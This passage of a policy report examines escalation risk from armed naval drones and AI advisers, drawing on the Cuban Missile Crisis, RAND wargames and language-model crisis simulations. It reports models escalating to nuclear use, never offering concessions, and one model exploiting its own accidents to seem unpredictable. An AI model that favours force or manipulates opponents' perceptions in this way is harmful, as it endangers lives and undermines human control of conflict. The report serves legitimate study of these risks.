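The budget also conflicts with the levels. Once an agent has used more than 40 per cent of its budget, the budget measure falls below 0.6 and the agent may take only reversible actions. A drone with a budget of 5 would therefore have to stop soon after spending 2, even if its operators had perfect control of it. A navy that adopted the scheme should keep the budget as a limit separate from the score.

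Nobody has validated the measures or the thresholds. Sahoo says the measures still need calibrating, operators may struggle with the extra work, and an enemy could deliberately lower the score to make the drones stand down. Forty drones with six measures each would give the watch officers 240 numbers to follow. There is also no agreed way to measure how well an agent has understood an order, so a reading of 0.7 might reflect very different levels of understanding in two agents.

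Time since the last contact and the number of irreversible actions are much easier to measure, and a navy could try reducing the drones' authority in steps based on those alone. For example, a drone might need approval for every shot after one minute without a confirmed check, lock its launcher after three minutes, and leave the channel after ten.

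## Planning for escalation between opposing forces

A drone that attacks the wrong vessel can start a war if the vessel's government thinks the attack was deliberate. Escalation, an increase in the violence or scope of a conflict, can happen even when neither side wants it. Besides attacking by accident, AI systems can escalate a crisis by reacting to an opponent's machines faster than leaders can intervene, or by giving leaders advice that favours force.

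### An accident that looks like an attack

Suppose one of the forty patrol drones loses its link and fires on a coastguard cutter from the neighbouring state, killing three people (the numbers for the strait are still illustrative). The navy soon learns that nobody ordered the attack, but the neighbour doesn't know this and may see some of the navy's efforts to contain the fault as threatening.

| Minutes after the shot | What happens in the navy | What the neighbour sees |
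|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody notices, because the link is down | A missile hits the cutter |
| 3 | The link returns, and the watch officer locks every launcher | Forty armed drones still over the strait |
| 10 | The drones start flying home in groups | Aircraft moving together, perhaps for a second attack |
| 15 | Engineers suspect a software fault | More drones on radar than an hour ago, because the navy has launched two to search for survivors |
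| 30 | Ministers are still discussing a statement | No message, and growing calls at home for retaliation |

The neighbour's leaders have to judge whether the attack was deliberate from the little they can see. Suppose they initially consider an accident and a deliberate attack equally likely. They expect a deliberate attack to stop at one missile 10 per cent of the time, and an accident 80 per cent of the time. After a single missile, the odds are 8 to 1 in favour of an accident. But if a shared flaw makes ten drones fire, the leaders might expect that many drones to fire in 60 per cent of deliberate attacks and only 5 per cent of accidents. The odds are then 12 to 1 in favour of a deliberate attack. A cap of two shots for the whole formation therefore limits the direct damage and makes war less likely.

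The leaders' conclusion also depends on their starting assumption. If relations are so bad that they start with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of a deliberate attack, they will still think a single missile was slightly more likely deliberate than not. The same malfunction is therefore much more dangerous during a crisis than at a calm time.

### Machines that react to each other

Two automated forces can escalate even if both work exactly as their designers intended. Suppose the neighbour also has armed drones, and let *r* be the number of shots each side fires for every shot it receives. If *r* is below 1, the exchange dies out, and the total number of shots is

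1 / (1 − r)

With *r* at 0.5, one accidental shot leads to about two shots in all. With *r* at 2, the volleys grow from 1 shot to 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. If each side takes 20 seconds to respond, the two forces fire 127 shots in two minutes, less time than the navy needs to stop its own fleet.

The cap also helps here. If the navy's drones can fire only twice and the neighbour's drones answer each shot with two of their own, the exchange ends after six shots. But four of those shots will have come from the neighbour's drones, and the navy's leaders will be under pressure to respond.

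CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a fear that AI will lead to "flash wars". The name refers to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, partly because trading programs were reacting to one another. Stock exchanges can halt trading when prices fall too fast, but nobody has the authority to halt two opposing navies. The crash shows that such feedback can happen between automated systems, but it is little guide to how likely it is between armed forces, which have not yet fought a flash war.

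### The U-2 shot down over Cuba

People also attack without their leaders' permission. In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war after the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. On October 27 Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without Moscow's permission, killing its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson.

The historian Serhii Plokhy reconstructed the decision in Air & Space Forces Magazine. Soviet troops had spent the night expecting an air attack. At about 8 a.m. their commander, General Issa Pliev, ordered them to fire only if the enemy attacked them directly. An hour later radar picked up the U-2, which spent more than an hour photographing Soviet positions. Regimental commanders kept asking for permission to shoot it down.

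Pliev, who had kidney disease, had gone to rest, and his deputies couldn't reach him. Two of them, Stepan Grechko and Leonid Garbuz, knew about his order. A radar operator told them the plane would be gone in five minutes, and Grechko decided to fire. The U-2 then vanished from the radar screens, but the order to shoot remained in force, and a missile crew fired when the plane reappeared.

Grechko and Garbuz used their initiative while out of contact, as mission command encourages, but they broke a limit in doing so. According to the *Memorandum from S. P. Ivanov and R. Malinovsky to N. S. Khrushchev* (1962), they wanted to stop the photographs from reaching the Americans, which was a sensible military reason. In his *Telegram from TROSTNIK* (1962), sent under a code name, the Soviet defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, rebuked Pliev only for being "too hasty".

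President Kennedy assumed that Moscow had chosen to escalate. He and his advisers couldn't reconcile the attack with a letter that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had sent the night before. The advisers had agreed days earlier that the United States should bomb the launch site if a U-2 was shot down, but Kennedy decided to wait. The news also alarmed Khrushchev, because a middle-ranking officer had made a decision that could have started a war. Plokhy thinks this fear was a key reason that Khrushchev accepted Kennedy's offer to end the crisis.

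### The submarine B-59

On the same day, American ships and aircraft were pursuing the Soviet submarine B-59, unaware that it carried one nuclear torpedo. The National Security Archive (2022), a research institute in Washington, has published an account by Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine's brigade, who was on board.

B-59 had to surface that night to charge its batteries. American planes flew 20 to 30 metres above it, shone searchlights at the bridge and fired more than 300 cannon shells near it. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, could barely see. According to other officers, he thought war had begun, ordered an emergency dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. He couldn't get below quickly because a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the stairway. Arkhipov, still outside, saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking and called Savitsky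 back, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

The accounts differ on some of this. In Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002), Vadim Orlov, the submarine's radio-intercept chief, says that Savitsky's outburst came before the submarine surfaced, and that he calmed down after talking to Arkhipov and a political officer. Arkhipov never said publicly that anyone had called for the nuclear torpedo, and he played down his own part. But he said that a captain in Savitsky's position could have dived by instinct, and that once underwater nobody would have asked whether the plane had been shooting at the submarine or past it.

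### Would machines have held back?

A software lock on the launchers would probably have done better than Grechko. If engineers had built Pliev's order into it, the battery could not have fired at an unarmed plane that was only taking photographs. A permission that expired when the target disappeared would have given the officers another chance to reconsider. However, an AI agent that interprets its orders might have reasoned as Grechko did, since shooting down the plane clearly helped to protect the missile sites, so the lock would have to be separate from the agent.

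The B-59 case is harder for a machine. Arkhipov had a better view than his captain, Savitsky, and understood why ships might fire near a submarine without wanting to sink it. A second sensor could provide the better view, but software that counts nearby gunfire as an attack would still classify the situation as an attack, as Savitsky did, and a second copy of it would give the same result. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at interpreting the signals that opponents send each other, especially signals meant to de-escalate.

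Delay helped in both cases. A blocked stairway delayed Savitsky for a few moments, and Kennedy had hours to think about the U-2. A drone has no such delay unless engineers add one. Savitsky's colleagues also wanted to survive, and fear can make people cautious as well as reckless.

Two of the three decisions described here, Grechko's and Savitsky's, went wrong under pressure and nearly caused a disaster. Despite Arkhipov's example, the events of 1962 are therefore poor evidence that people can generally be trusted to show restraint. They are better evidence for giving a second person the time and authority to object.

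### RAND's 2020 wargame

In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), RAND described a wargame in which human players commanded forces with many AI and autonomous systems. The United States, Japan and South Korea faced China. A move-by-move summary by the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research organisation, shows how the fighting grew:

1. The United States and Japan held a naval exercise with their ships' missile defences set to work fully autonomously. China only watched.
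2. On its AI system's advice, China sent one destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The American players couldn't see the point of this, and the blockade failed.
3. China began attacking shipping and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship.
4. The United States and Japan sent forces to hunt Chinese submarines, and China shot down their uncrewed aircraft.
5. They sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths.
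6. China fired missiles at their fleets, which withdrew with casualties.

When the game ended, the American players said they would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers next.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation, in which one side acts deliberately but doesn't realise how the other will respond. According to the summary, escalation may also have occurred because the American players did not understand a move that an AI system had proposed, and because the Chinese players may have thought that attacking machines was low-risk.

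The game is limited evidence because it was one exploratory exercise, and other players might have made different choices. RAND also ran it before armed forces had large numbers of such systems and before the current generation of language models. It is more useful for identifying misunderstandings to plan for than for forecasting.

### Language models in command

RAND has pointed out that an AI system with no connection to any weapon can still affect escalation by advising people who have weapons. For example, the targeting agent ashore could give an officer three options for responding to the neighbour's ships, all of them violent.

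*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi et al., 2024) tested how five language models behave in a crisis. In each simulation, one model played the leaders of eight fictional countries, choosing from a fixed list of actions that ranged from diplomatic visits to nuclear attack. All five models escalated to some extent, often in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a country used nuclear weapons. Those models are now several generations old.

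*Human vs. Machine* (2024), led by Max Lamparth, compared 107 national security experts with players simulated by language models in a fictional US-China crisis. According to Payne's later summary in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario.

Payne's own experiment was longer and more detailed. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play in pairs as the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action didn't have to match the announcement.

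Payne's game also included accidents. It occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one and informed only that model. The opponent had to infer whether the attack was intended, like the neighbour's leaders after the attack on the cutter.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. In 76 per cent, at least one side reached the level of threatening a strategic nuclear attack, meaning one on the opponent's homeland. The table gives the share of each model's appearances in which it reached each level, including by accident.

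| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear threats and attacks. No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when it was losing.

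Accidents happened in 86 per cent of games. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident made an already very aggressive choice more violent. The same kind of accident might have been survivable earlier in the crisis. Some models also tried to benefit from their own accidents. After one accident, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its opponent might now believe it was willing to escalate unpredictably.

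GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons far more often when games had a deadline. In games without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its appearances and lost every game against another model. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75 per cent. A navy that tested such a model only in slow, open-ended scenarios could easily conclude that it was cautious.

### How far simulated choices predict real ones

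League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, got very different results in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* They simulated a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states. In the first version, the AI players carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, one side had extra tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war. In the third, the analysts told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

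League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, but chance probably doesn't explain why their results differed from Payne's. If the true rate of nuclear use were 95 per cent, three games without it would happen about once in 8,000 attempts. A difference in the games or the models is a more likely explanation. League and Dawson suspect the objective, but they also let players describe their moves freely instead of choosing from a list, and they can't tell which difference was responsible.

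Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie instead blame the texts that models learn from, which contain much more about deterrence and coercion than about de-escalation. Both explanations could be right, since a model might know many ways to threaten an opponent but use them only when given a reason. League and Dawson propose testing this by running a few hundred games with one model and changing only the objective and the format of the moves, which would take fairly few resources.

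More games with the same model would measure its tendencies more precisely, including any bias, but would not show whether it would behave the same way in a real crisis. Nobody has fought a war between nuclear powers that could serve as a comparison, and human players also take more risks in a game than they might with real missiles on the way. Even historical tests can mislead, because a model may reproduce history it learned in training. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever else had happened.

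Payne's 95 per cent is therefore not an estimate of how often AI advisers would recommend nuclear weapons. In a government, people would also decide whether to follow the advice, and newer models have replaced the three he tested. But his results and League and Dawson's both show that advice can depend heavily on how someone describes the task. A planner can test this by giving the targeting agent the same incident with the coastguard cutter several hundred times, with and without a deadline, and with orders to "win" or to "keep the strait open". If the agent recommends force much more often under one wording, officers shouldn't rely on its advice in a crisis.

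### Do drones lower the stakes?

One argument for uncrewed forces is that nobody dies when an enemy destroys them, so governments have less reason to retaliate. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump called off a retaliatory attack shortly before it was due, saying an estimated 150 deaths would not be proportionate to losing an unmanned drone. He would have found it much harder to call off the attack if Iran had killed a crew.

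According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's summary, RAND similarly concluded that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and most of the forces in danger are machines, and most likely when machines make the decisions and people are in danger. On this view, the number of people on the battlefield and the number making decisions have separate effects, so asking whether "autonomy" as a whole makes war more likely is misleading.

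However, governments may take more risks with machines and attack them more readily. In the wargame, shooting down uncrewed aircraft led to the sinking of a crewed submarine. In March 2023, a Russian fighter hit an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea, forcing its operators to crash it. Russia might have been more careful around a plane with people on board.

Suppose crewed patrols clash with the neighbour twice a year, and each clash has a 1 per cent chance of leading to war. The yearly risk of war is about 2 per cent. If drones reduce the chance per clash to 0.3 per cent but increase the number of clashes to ten, the yearly risk rises to about 3 per cent. Nobody has good figures for either effect, so a planner should count clashes after the drones arrive and not assume that less serious clashes mean a lower yearly risk.

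The argument also applies only to attacks *on* drones. The coastguard cutter had a crew, and their deaths matter no less because the aircraft that killed them was uncrewed. RAND also found that crewed forces may be better at deterring attacks. An enemy knows that sinking a crewed ship will probably start a war.

### A threat that leaves something to chance

A government may sometimes want its opponent to think that it can't fully control its forces. The economist Thomas Schelling explained why in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A threat to start a nuclear war on purpose isn't very believable, because carrying it out would be suicidal. A threat to do something that only risks war, such as sending troops into a tense area, is more believable, because events might then get out of hand without anyone deciding to start a nuclear war. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to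 chance".

Suppose that controlling the strait is worth 20 to the navy's government and 10 to the neighbour's, and that a war would cost each of them 1,000. The navy's government sends armed drones that it admits might act unexpectedly, creating a 1.5 per cent chance of an accidental war. The expected cost to each side is

0.015 × 1,000 = 15

The navy's government can accept that because the strait is worth 20 to it, but the neighbour would rather give up a prize worth 10. In this example, the threat works for any chance of war between 1 and 2 per cent.

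Some evidence suggests that opponents take automated threats seriously. Payne cites an experiment by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz (2025), which found that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more believable because people have less control over them. In RAND's wargame, players changed how autonomous their systems were to show resolve, but the signal didn't always work. China only watched when the American and Japanese ships switched their defences to full autonomy.

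The strategy is also fragile. If the true chance of war is 3 per cent, the navy's government is accepting an expected loss of 30 to gain something worth 20. Testers would struggle to tell 1.5 per cent from 3 per cent even if the neighbour's reaction were predictable. The neighbour can use the same strategy, and the two governments may keep raising the risk while each waits for the other to give way. In Payne's games, Gemini cultivated a reputation for unpredictability and won only a third of those it played against the other models.

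The strategy also makes genuine accidents more dangerous. If a government has boasted about drones it can't control, its neighbour may treat every incident as deliberate pressure. A government can also order an attack and blame the software, so its opponents have good reason to doubt claims of a malfunction. A navy whose purpose is to keep merchant ships moving benefits more from appearing in control than from appearing dangerous.

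### What a navy can do alone

The easiest way to avoid hitting the neighbour's ships is to keep armed drones away from them. The drones' missiles have a range of 8 kilometres, and a drone flying at 100 knots covers almost another 8 in the two and a half minutes needed to stop the drone fleet. Armed drones should therefore stay about 16 kilometres away from the neighbour's official vessels where the strait is wide enough. Unarmed drones can patrol the narrower parts.

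**Slower permissions.** Commanders usually loosen permission to fire as a crisis worsens, because an attack becomes more likely. But the neighbour also becomes more likely to misread a mistake. In the exchange of volleys described above, if the navy's drones had to wait an extra minute before each response, the two sides would fire 15 shots in the first two and a half minutes instead of more than 127. The delay would give the watch officer time to stop her own fleet. It would also leave tankers less protected from a sudden attack, so crewed warships should stay near enough to defend them.

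**Visible recall.** Locking a launcher won't reassure the neighbour if it can't see that the launcher is locked. After an accident, the drones could turn on their lights and transponders, climb to an agreed height and fly home along a route the navy has published. The navy should practise this in peacetime, so that the neighbour has seen it before and doesn't mistake it for the start of another attack. Two or three unarmed drones can stay behind to watch the strait.

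The navy should agree the first message with ministers before the patrol starts. It might give the time and place of the shot, state that the launchers are locked, describe the recall and offer help with the rescue. It should not name an unconfirmed cause. After the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, American officials first said that the plane had been descending and was outside the commercial air corridor. Both claims were wrong, which made later explanations harder to believe.

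A suspicious government may not believe a statement alone, so the navy could also share radar tracks and the drone's record of its last orders, perhaps through a country that both sides trust. Some of this data would reveal how the drones work, so planners need to decide in advance what they are willing to release.

Since Payne's models never offered a concession, a person should add at least one peaceful option to any list an AI agent produces in a crisis. Officers should avoid giving the agent an artificial deadline.

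### Rules that both sides know

The best-known model for preventing such incidents is the agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 after years of collisions and near misses at sea. It required ships to keep clear of each other and banned them from simulating attacks by aiming weapons at passing ships. It also banned them from shining searchlights, like those that blinded Savitsky in 1962, at each other's bridges. Crews would use agreed signals, and each side would normally give three to five days' notice of dangerous activities. Naval officers from both countries met every year to discuss complaints.

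The agreement governed actions that the other crew could see, and it did not require either side to give up weapons or trust the other's intentions. A similar agreement could therefore work for drones without either side revealing its software. It might set a minimum distance from crewed ships, define a signal meaning "this drone has lost its link", and ban drones from pointing weapons at coastguard vessels.

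Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* reports that some existing rules require precautions an uncrewed vessel can't take, such as keeping a lookout on board, while others cover only vessels and aircraft with crews. The article describes a tabletop exercise run by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the Hoover Institution, in which the United States and China each sent large numbers of drones into a South China Sea crisis. The experts concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for drones even if China refused to follow them.

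Tom Shugart, the retired submarine commander who organised the exercise, argues that the United States would give up very little, because it would probably program its drones to behave safely anyway. Public rules would also put pressure on China. Even if only one side's machines behave predictably, there are fewer ways for an accident to happen.

This is convincing for rules about distance and signals. But like the cap and the timer, rules about when drones retreat should stay secret, because an opponent could exploit them.

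### Hotlines and the US–China channel

Leaders also need a fast way to explain an accident. In October 1962 formal messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive, and the following year their governments set up a direct link. Such a link is only useful if the other side answers, and China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. The navy in the strait should therefore call the neighbour's coastguard regularly about routine matters, so that officers on both sides know whom to expect on the line.

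After Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in September 2026, the White House announced a "communication channel" for AI incidents, Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported. The two governments also agreed to talks on AI's risks and benefits, which the United States calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue. The announcement did not specify when the channel would open, which incidents it would cover, or what information the two sides would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

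A direct alert channel between the US and China would let each side promptly warn the other about serious incidents, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a November 10 speech reported in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Two days later, the countries were still developing the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Planners therefore shouldn't count on it yet.

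For a US-China channel on AI incidents to work, each government would first need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other, and would probably need technical staff to handle the warnings. A government also can't warn anyone about an incident that it doesn't know it caused, and OpenAI took nine days to connect its own agents to the Hugging Face break-in.

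The experts VOA interviewed were mostly thinking of other incidents, such as an AI agent breaking into computer systems or accidentally shutting down a hospital. The agreement might not cover a patrol drone that fires on a coastguard cutter, even if both countries were parties to it. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution thinks an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. A deadly attack at sea should too, because the neighbour's captains may decide how to respond within minutes. Before the first sortie, the navy should agree with the neighbour on who calls whom after a shot, on which line and in which language.
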